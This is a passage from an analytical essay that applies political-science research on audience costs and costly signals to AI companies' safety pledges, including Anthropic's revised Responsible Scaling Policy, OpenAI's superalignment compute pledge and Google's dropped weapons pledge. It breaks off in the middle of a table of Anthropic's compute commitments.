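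Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 Americans online in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over some territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, the threat was no more convincing at 2 than at 0, but it was more convincing at 10. Reducible costs made it more convincing even at 2. The costs of real threats aren't given as numbers, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a public pledge with a mild penalty for breaking it may be no more convincing than one with no penalty.

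A data centre that an AI company builds to train its next model is both a sunk cost, because the company cannot get the money back by stopping, and a reducible one, because it can use the building if it carries on. Building one should do more than a press release to convince rivals that the company means to race. It also makes racing cheaper from then on, much as a nearly finished nuclear plant is cheaper to complete.

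### Three costs that are easily confused with it

Audience costs and sunk costs both result from past actions, but only audience costs should affect a decision. The leader in the example incurs the audience cost of 15 only by settling, so it is rational to take it into account. The leader's country may still be worse off, because it loses 30 instead of 20 so that the leader can avoid a punishment of 15.

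A country that backs down may also damage its reputation abroad, so that other governments doubt its next threat. This can happen even if the country never threatened anyone. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, quote Schelling's remark that someone who declines a public invitation to play chicken has "just played". They use the term audience cost only for the domestic penalty a leader faces for failing to carry out a public threat.

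Finally, people may dislike the policy itself. Voters who wanted a war will punish a leader who avoids it, whether or not the leader threatened one. In the example, that anger is part of the 20. Similarly, investors may sell their shares because an AI company has fallen behind. Their selling adds an audience cost only if they would have sold fewer shares had the company never promised to lead.

To isolate the audience cost, a researcher must compare two leaders who reach the same outcome, only one of whom made a promise. Such pairs are rare in history, so political scientists turned to surveys.

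### Measuring the penalty

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some people read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to use force but did nothing when the invader kept going. The United States stayed out in both stories, so any difference in approval should come from the broken threat. Approval of the president was 16 percentage points lower in the second group.

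Tomz varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake. The penalty for backing down appeared across a wide range of these conditions and grew when the president had gone beyond words to a display or limited use of force. Of those who disapproved, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Researchers have since run a version of the test in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, and found results similar to the American ones.

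Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that the president who stayed out had also never made a threat. The 16 points could therefore include a belligerence cost, which is a penalty for threatening force in the first place, as well as a penalty for breaking a promise. Their experiment separated the two and suggested that earlier studies may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. The relative size of the two penalties varied considerably with the audience, so the same retreat could anger one leader's supporters and relieve another's.

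*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* attributes most of the audience costs measured in earlier experiments to perceived incompetence. Readers of the stories in those experiments may conclude that a president who threatened an invader and failed to stop it is incompetent, and lower their approval for that reason. A company that promised to be first with some AI capability and came second might likewise suffer more for coming second than for breaking its promise.

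Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) objects that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so audience cost experiments may reveal little about foreign policy. This objection matters less for AI, because a general dislike of people who go back on their word would apply to a chief executive as well as to a president.

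*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether party loyalty protects a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. The experiment took place during the presidential transition of 2016, when the United States was sharply divided. It told respondents that the leader was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, though both were more forgiving when he said that backing down was in America's interest. However, the respondents had not yet seen him in office, and it is easier to judge one imaginary decision than to turn against a leader one has followed for years.

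For lock-in, the more useful comparison is between backing down and carrying out the threat. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) made this comparison and found that the penalty for backing down could be so large that in some circumstances a president would lose less approval by going to war, even a war the president would not win. This corresponds to the 15 in the example outweighing the gap of 10. But approval is only part of what a president cares about, and few leaders would start a war just to avoid a temporary drop in approval.

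### Breaking a promise to hold back

Most research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten to act and then don't. But if audiences object to inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises restraint and then acts. For example, Abraham Lincoln said in his 1861 inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the South, but by the end of June he was planning an attack in Virginia.

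In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested the idea on 2,226 Americans recruited online in the summer of 2014. They used Tomz's story of an invasion and varied what the president said and did. The table shows the share of participants who approved of how the president handled the invasion.

| What the president said | Kept out of the war | Sent troops |
|---|---|---|
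| The United States will stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | 29% | 53% |

Among presidents who stayed out, one who had threatened to intervene did 22 points worse than one who had kept their word. Among presidents who sent troops, one who had promised to stay out did 12 points worse. Levy and colleagues call the first failure backing out and the second backing in, and the difference between the two penalties was statistically significant. Presidents who kept their word did about equally well whether they fought or stayed out (53% and 51%), so this audience had no strong average preference between the policies. Citing new information removed the penalty for backing out and nearly removed the penalty for backing in.

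Levy and colleagues suggest why audience costs might be smaller for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat. In their story, the president stated exactly what would trigger the threat, so readers could easily see that he had broken it. The promise to stay out had no conditions, and some readers may have taken it to mean "for now". Readers were also more likely to assume that a president had learned something new if he went in than if he backed down.

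The penalty for backing in may also be fragile. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. Presidents who backed out lost approval again, but those who backed in did not. With one result on each side, it is unclear whether the 2014 finding was a fluke or Americans' views about intervention had changed.

An AI company that promises restraint and then speeds up resembles the president who broke a promise to stay out, while one that promises a breakthrough by a certain date and then slows down resembles the president who did not carry out a threat. If the results carry over, abandoning a race carries higher audience costs than abandoning restraint, and the difference grows when the promise of restraint is vague. OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" leaves even more room for a reversal than the president's promise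 did. However, Levy and colleagues' respondents were evenly split on the policy, whereas many American voters in 2026 disliked AI data centres, so abandoning restraint could carry the higher audience costs.

### The case against audience costs

Snyder and Borghard reviewed international crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. They argue that the theory depends on four assumptions that seldom hold.

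For audience costs to make threats credible, leaders would have to want to commit themselves, but most try to keep their options open. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that committed the threatener to anything new. Leaders preferred vague warnings of "grave consequences". The Eisenhower administration promised to answer aggression at places and with means of its own choosing, which left it free to do almost anything. A leader who speaks this way can later say that the threat did not cover the case.

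The public would also have to care more about consistency than about the policy itself. In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British government published its hard-line diplomatic letters, and observers thought this had made compromise impossible. But the British public had been furious since it learned of the French advance, and cabinet hardliners were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm, though he was inclined to be more flexible. On Snyder and Borghard's reading, the demand for firmness led to the publication, so audience costs add nothing to the explanation.

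They also argue that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. The foreign government being threatened would have to understand the mechanism, find out how the other leader's public felt, and conclude that the leader was trapped. Psychologists have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than pressure. A rival who thinks this way will overlook the public pressure on the leader.

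Snyder and Borghard say the clearest proof of audience costs would be a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out. They found no such case, though they looked closely at crises where the theory ought to do well. At Suez in 1956, Britain issued a clear ultimatum and later backed down, but the public did not punish its leaders for that. In the Iran hostage crisis, the American public punished President Carter, but the punishment might have come from people who had wanted a tougher policy all along.

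Others reached similar conclusions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *Audience Costs* (2012), examined a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any in which the mechanism played much of a role. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), reexamined statistical studies that had found democracies' threats more effective, and found that those studies relied on databases full of disputes in which nobody had made a relevant threat. In their own set of military threats, democracies were no more successful than other governments.

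Applied to AI, this criticism suggests that voters who don't want a race will not punish a leader for leaving one. Audience costs could still come from people who do want a race, such as some investors and officials, but those costs would be hard to tell apart from ordinary disagreement with the decision.

### Penalties that nobody sees

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians see few of the heaviest penalties. Kenneth Schultz set out this problem in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001). Suppose half of all leaders would lose 5 by backing down and the other half would lose 40. A bluff has an even chance of working and gains the leader 20 if it does. The first group expects to gain 7.5 from bluffing (½ × 20 − ½ × 5) and the second expects to lose 10 (½ × 40 − ½ × 20), so only the first group bluffs.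 A historian who studies the failed bluffs will find an average penalty of 5, although the average across all leaders is 22.5.

Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders try to avoid audience costs, but think defenders of the theory rely too heavily on this to explain why punishment is rarely observed. A threat convinces a rival only if the leader risks punishment for backing down, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so some punishments should be visible. The defence also assumes that leaders foresee the penalty. Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy, who studied Britain's part in the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–4, argue that leaders may not be aware of audience costs at all. If so, leaders would not avoid them, and historians should find more punished retreats than they do.

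*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) models countries that face disputes repeatedly, and estimates the audience costs that would best explain the record of real disputes. These estimates depend on the model being right, but the model includes an effect that examples of a single dispute miss. A country may accept a large penalty for backing down today if it expects the peace that follows to last, but is much less willing to if it expects the dispute to resume. A company or government considering a slowdown in AI would similarly have to judge whether its rivals would keep to it.

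The experiments and the histories conflict less than they appear to. Many people disapprove of a broken threat when a survey describes one. In a real crisis, the retreat competes with other news, the leader explains it, and most people judge the result. Both sets of evidence are consistent with a modest penalty that is seldom decisive. In the example, such a penalty keeps a leader from backing down only if that leader was already close to carrying on.

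### Leaders without voters

Fearon expected democracies to generate larger audience costs than other governments. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that most dictators are also accountable, usually to the elites who keep them in power. For audience costs to make a threat credible, Weeks says, people at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader could be punished.

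Officials find it hard to act together against a leader because each would join a plot if enough others did, but one who rebels alone may go to prison. A leader who controls the secret police can keep officials from finding out what the others think. In 1964 the Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev waited until they were sure of the support of the KGB, the state security service, which he did not control. Nearly all of these officials kept their jobs afterwards. Elites whose careers depend on the leader, such as relatives or personal protégés, have much less reason to punish a mistake.

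When Weeks distinguished between types of autocracy in the data on military disputes, democracies no longer had a significant advantage over most of them in showing resolve. The weaker signallers were personal dictatorships, some monarchies, and regimes too new or unstable for foreigners to read. *Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* also finds variation among autocracies, measured by whether alternative rulers are available and how hard it is to mobilise against the current one. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, add that audiences can punish leaders only for what they hear about, so a free press matters as well as elections.

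Jessica Chen Weiss's *Powerful Patriots* (2014) examines audience costs in China through the government's handling of nationalist protests. These protests are dangerous to the government because a crowd denouncing a foreign country may turn on its own leaders if they back down. Allowing protests therefore makes it harder to back down, while stopping them leaves room for compromise. The government allowed protests in 1999 after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but held protesters back in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane.

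Weiss and Allan Dafoe later measured opinion directly in two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, much as Americans do. But they approved of bluster, meaning tough, vague talk that the government did not act on. A government that can win approval with bluster has little reason to make precise threats, and foreign rivals can largely discount its vague ones. Statements that a country will lead the world in AI seem closer to bluster than to a threat to act under specific conditions.

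Many observers concluded that power in China had become concentrated in Xi Jinping when the country abolished presidential term limits in 2018. If they are right, Weeks's argument predicts that party elites are less able to punish him for backing down than they were to punish his predecessors. That would make it easier for him to change course on AI, so he would have more trouble convincing Washington that he couldn't.

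AI companies also answer to a fairly small audience of directors, large investors and staff, and Weeks's conditions apply to them reasonably well. A researcher who resigns alone is easy to replace, but an open letter with a thousand signatures shows each signer that others feel the same way. However, staff who own shares lose money if their protest damages the company, so their fortunes depend on the leadership's, much as a protégé's do. Outsiders also have trouble observing a company's internal politics. If rival companies cannot tell that staff would revolt over a broken safety promise, the threat of revolt may restrain the chief executive without giving those rivals any reason to trust the promise.

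## What it has cost AI companies to break promises of restraint

An AI company that promises to hold back is tying its hands, and rivals have reason to believe the promise only if breaking it would hurt the company. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI using the four kinds of signalling cost that Quek distinguishes. For example, a public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, while building the facilities to test them is a sunk cost.

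Imbrie and colleagues cite the delayed release of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as one example of a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic had a version ready in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and set off a rush of competing products. The delay meant giving up the chance to be first. But that was a sunk cost, so it gave Anthropic no reason to hold back a second time. Anthropic's written promises were more likely to tie its hands.

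### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for keeping safeguards ahead of its models' abilities. The plan used AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A Level 3 model, for instance, might substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, so Anthropic would have to protect it against theft and misuse. Anthropic's central promise was to stop scaling, or hold back new models, if it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements.

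Anthropic presented this as a promise that did not depend on its rivals. In a note on how to measure risk, it added that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it described the policy as one "we are unilaterally adopting". As late as March 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

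The exceptions were less prominent. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

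Anthropic had also dropped smaller promises before. In 2023 it promised to define its Level 4 tests before it first trained a Level 3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May 2025 it decided that Level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. That month it also released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger Level 3 protections, and a critic published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

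Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now recommends measures that would keep catastrophic risks low if the whole industry took them, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise unilaterally to keep its Level 3 protections, to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to publish safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. The appendix covers three situations and defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

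| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
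| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

This is a contingent pledge, a promise that states in advance the conditions under which it applies or lapses. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas now it begins with looser ones and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind. If every company adopted the same terms, a close race would never trigger the stricter safeguards, because no company would have a clear lead and each would be waiting for evidence that all the others were already safe.

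Anthropic also judges for itself whether any of these conditions holds. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a line that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Because that line commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, outsiders could not tell if the company broke it.

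### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but said it wanted to prepare for it.

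Anthropic (2026) also cited practical difficulties. It had hoped that a model would cross a danger threshold clearly enough to help it persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high either. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest security also looked out of reach for one company, since the research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

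Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a reason that bears more directly on audience costs. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but this part of his account reflects poorly on the company. He says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause and could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he saw "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, however, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a lower threshold, for automating an entry-level researcher's work, while conceding that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

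In Fearon's model of a crisis, everyone can see whether a leader has backed down. When an AI company promises restraint, the company itself decides when the promise applies. A heavier penalty for breaking the promise gives the company a stronger reason to keep it, but also a stronger reason to conclude that it does not need to pause yet.

Karnofsky also describes a case where the promise worked. To meet the Level 3 requirements, many teams had to cooperate on filters that stop users from tricking the models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a very similar policy. He thinks the goal was effective because it was ambitious but achievable, and the prospect of embarrassment and bad performance reviews is enough to make staff pursue such goals. He sees no plausible way to protect models from state hackers on the timescale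 that Anthropic's leaders expect, short of a pause that might last years. So the policy changed what the company did when the burden was moderate, and Anthropic rewrote it before the burden became very large.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had not yet had to pause over any model, so on a literal reading it withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. Critics reply that people had understood the policy differently and that Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes someone's complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger, the senior Anthropic researcher who later supported Coxon, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong,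 says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger defended himself by saying that he had described where the lines were, but had not said the company would never move them. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true, but was surprised at how few people had given specifics.

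The critics have the stronger case. Anthropic used the words "commit" and "unilaterally" when it described the policy to a government, and Karnofsky himself accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should be held to account. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but still thought it had made future trust harder. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more positive, because they would rather have an honest account of a company's limits than a commitment it won't follow. They worry more that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might copy the retreat without copying the new risk reports.

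How much a retreat from a promise damages a company depends on what people believed beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the faintest faith in Anthropic's policy. Since critics like him had never trusted the policy, Anthropic could lose trust only among its supporters and people who were undecided.

### Who made Anthropic pay

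Journalists noticed immediately, and Mowshowitz reports that almost all the mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Semafor reported that the company had "dropped its pledge", and Futurism suggested that it might be heading down the same path as its rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the survey experiment by Levy and colleagues, this kind of appeal to changed circumstances nearly removed the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. How well it worked on newspaper readers is unknown, because nobody seems to have polled them.

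There is no sign that investors minded, and someone who buys shares for the return would probably welcome the end of a promise to stop work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, and interprets its share filing to mean that it will slow down only if the industry does. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts the company's value at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November, and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Nolan does not link that fall to the company's safety promises, and AI shares in general had been falling.

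The filing shows that Anthropic thinks its reputation is worth money. It warned investors that safety measures might not keep up with its models and that this could lead to "reputational harm" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also listed Amodei's personal reputation among the risks. But companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages.

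The documented worry among customers is that AI companies will slow down, not that they will break promises to do so. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in September 2026 that promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down had unsettled some of their customers. A business that builds its products on Claude may well care whether Anthropic is reliable, but it also wants better models to keep arriving, so it has little reason to want Anthropic to keep a promise to stop releasing them.

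The best-known resignation at Anthropic in 2026, Coxon's, came more than six months after the rewrite. The statement Axios quoted was about the race with OpenAI and did not mention the policy. The resignation is therefore evidence that staff punish racing, but only weak evidence that they punish a withdrawn pledge. Those who stayed had reasons not to object. Habryka observed that the senior employees who had vouched for the policy had become extremely rich.

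The American government put Anthropic under much more pressure for keeping a promise than for dropping one. The same week that Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety policy, the Pentagon was demanding that it lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the administration declared it a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products. No regulator took comparable action over the withdrawn pledge, and it is unclear whether any could have. California and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets those requirements mainly through a separate document, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy without changing that document.

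The clearest penalty came from academics, campaigners and former allies. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released the day before the shares began trading, says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing, and quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

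In this case, at least, the people imposing the penalty named the weakened pledges as a reason. But they also objected to the race towards self-improving AI and to Anthropic's lobbying, and it is hard to say how many would have signed over the pledges alone. One signatory was Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI and so probably did not sign because a promise to pause had been weakened. "Quietly" is a poor description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on its website with a long explanation, but it fits the 2025 changes better. The share sale went ahead the next day.

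Anthropic also continued to show restraint after withdrawing the promise. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards improved (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nothing in its policy seems to have obliged it to do so.

### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons

Breaking a promise had more visible consequences for OpenAI, which lost senior staff. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, a problem it called superalignment. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".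 *Fortune* then reported that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised share. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks.

Even this promise left OpenAI some room, because it had pledged the computing power to a problem rather than a particular team and had not said how much it would provide in any one year. It could therefore claim to have until 2027. When five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman replied that it would give at least 20% to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was a much easier promise to keep, because work on the safety of existing products would count towards it. Whatever investors thought of the episode, in October 2024 they put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, nearly twice what it had been worth at the start of the year.

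In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The new version allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A company that uses such a clause can say it is following its policy, so it may escape some of the blame for a retreat. But the clause makes the original promise less convincing to rivals, because one careless competitor could be enough to release OpenAI from it.

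Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance after the employee pressure that led to it had weakened. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it removed both promises from its principles. Human rights groups and some employees objected, but there was no protest on the scale of 2018.

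Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 7% of its market value the next day, but analysts blamed the fall on financial news it had announced on the same afternoon as the change. Its cloud business had disappointed investors, and it planned to spend $75 billion on equipment and buildings that year.

### How often anyone checks

These famous cases may give a misleading impression of how often companies keep their pledges and how often outsiders notice when they don't. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on eight promises that the Biden administration had obtained from them, starting in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI did best with 83%. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11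 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some of those companies may have good security that they keep private, but any audience that might punish them must also rely on what they disclose.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and others joined later. Twelve frameworks had appeared by late 2025, when Lily Stelling and colleagues graded them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies follow them, so a company could fully keep its Seoul promise and still score near the bottom. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without publishing full safety information at the time, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the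 Seoul commitments. Google denied this, and the letter had no legal force.

Corporate climate targets offer a comparison with far more cases. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. About 60% met their targets, 9% (88 companies) missed them, and 31% stopped mentioning them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to a missed target in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet the companies' media coverage and ratings had improved when they announced the targets.

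If the chance of being caught is 3 in 88, a company has a financial reason to keep its promise only if exposure would cost it more than about 29 times what it would gain by breaking it. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its change itself and the press reported it widely, so the chance of notice was close to 1. Since Anthropic withdrew the promise anyway, it must have expected the penalty to be smaller than the loss from keeping it, which Karnofsky thought might mean a pause of several years. More scrutiny would therefore do little to deter companies from breaking promises that large, but it could do more to deter smaller changes, such as those of spring 2025, which few people outside the field noticed.

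## Target dates and spending commitments at AI companies

AI companies have faced few consequences for dropping promises of restraint. They also promise speed by announcing dates for new abilities and signing contracts for computing power. Heavy spending on these promises does not by itself prove escalation of commitment, though the amounts make it easy to suspect.

### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman called it only "plausible" that OpenAI would meet its target dates of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated researcher, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He added on X that the company might totally fail to meet the goal, but that the public should know about it. Admitting this when setting a target lowers the audience costs of missing it.

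The dates helped OpenAI in several ways. On the same livestream, Altman said the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, and a machine that does research would be one reason to need that much. He also called the goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, so recruits knew what they would be working on, though nobody has measured how many joined for that reason. In September 2026 OpenAI cited its progress in arguing that the law should require it and its rivals to report publicly on their progress towards AI that builds better AI.

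OpenAI says it met the first target date. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged its own success. Altman's 2025 post described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips. The 2026 definition does not mention chips and requires only a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's own data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This does not refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but OpenAI might have missed the date under a stricter definition. A company that can adjust the definition of its goal has little need to spend more to avoid missing a date.

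### Musk's forecasts

Musk has missed his dates more openly. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. His dates have been too early, but perhaps not by much, since Axios reported that by September 2026 leaders at OpenAI and Nvidia were openly speaking of the arrival of AGI.

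He has also missed dates for his own products. In 2025 he said Grok 5, xAI's next model, could be ready by the end of the year, then moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, told investors in a filing that Grok 5 was still training (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Musk has used his forecasts to warn of danger and call for oversight, as well as to promote his company. The month after the 2024 forecast, xAI raised $6 billion. It raised another $20 billion in January 2026, just after the first target date for Grok 5 passed, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. Investors did not visibly punish him, though they may have discounted his dates from the start or cared more about his rockets.

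Elon Musk's forecasts about Tesla's cars have caused him more trouble than his prediction that AI would outsmart every human by 2025. A missed date does more damage when people have bought something because of it, and nobody bought a product that depended on the AI prediction. Tesla customers paid thousands of dollars for a "Full Self-Driving" package while Musk repeatedly predicted that the cars would soon drive themselves. In August 2025, a federal judge in California allowed some of them to sue as a group.

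### What a contract changes

A company that has already spent money on a project can still stop and keep whatever it has left, but a contract for future payments may remove that option. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $10 billion for computing power next year, and its only use for that computing power is a model that would earn $6 billion. It should have turned the project down before signing. After signing, it owes the $10 billion either way, so it loses $4 billion if it trains the model and $10 billion if it leaves the machines idle. The company is therefore right to train the model, even though the contract was a mistake.

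The exit terms can reverse that decision. If the company can cancel for a fee of $3 billion, or sell the computing power to someone else for $7 billion, it loses only $3 billion by stopping. To judge whether a company is locked in, an observer needs to know the cost of leaving, which the headline total does not show.

Anthropic's share filing describes these terms in unusual detail. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts its computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion in early November 2026. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table shows the four largest suppliers whose terms are described by Sean and Zinner (2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

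| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
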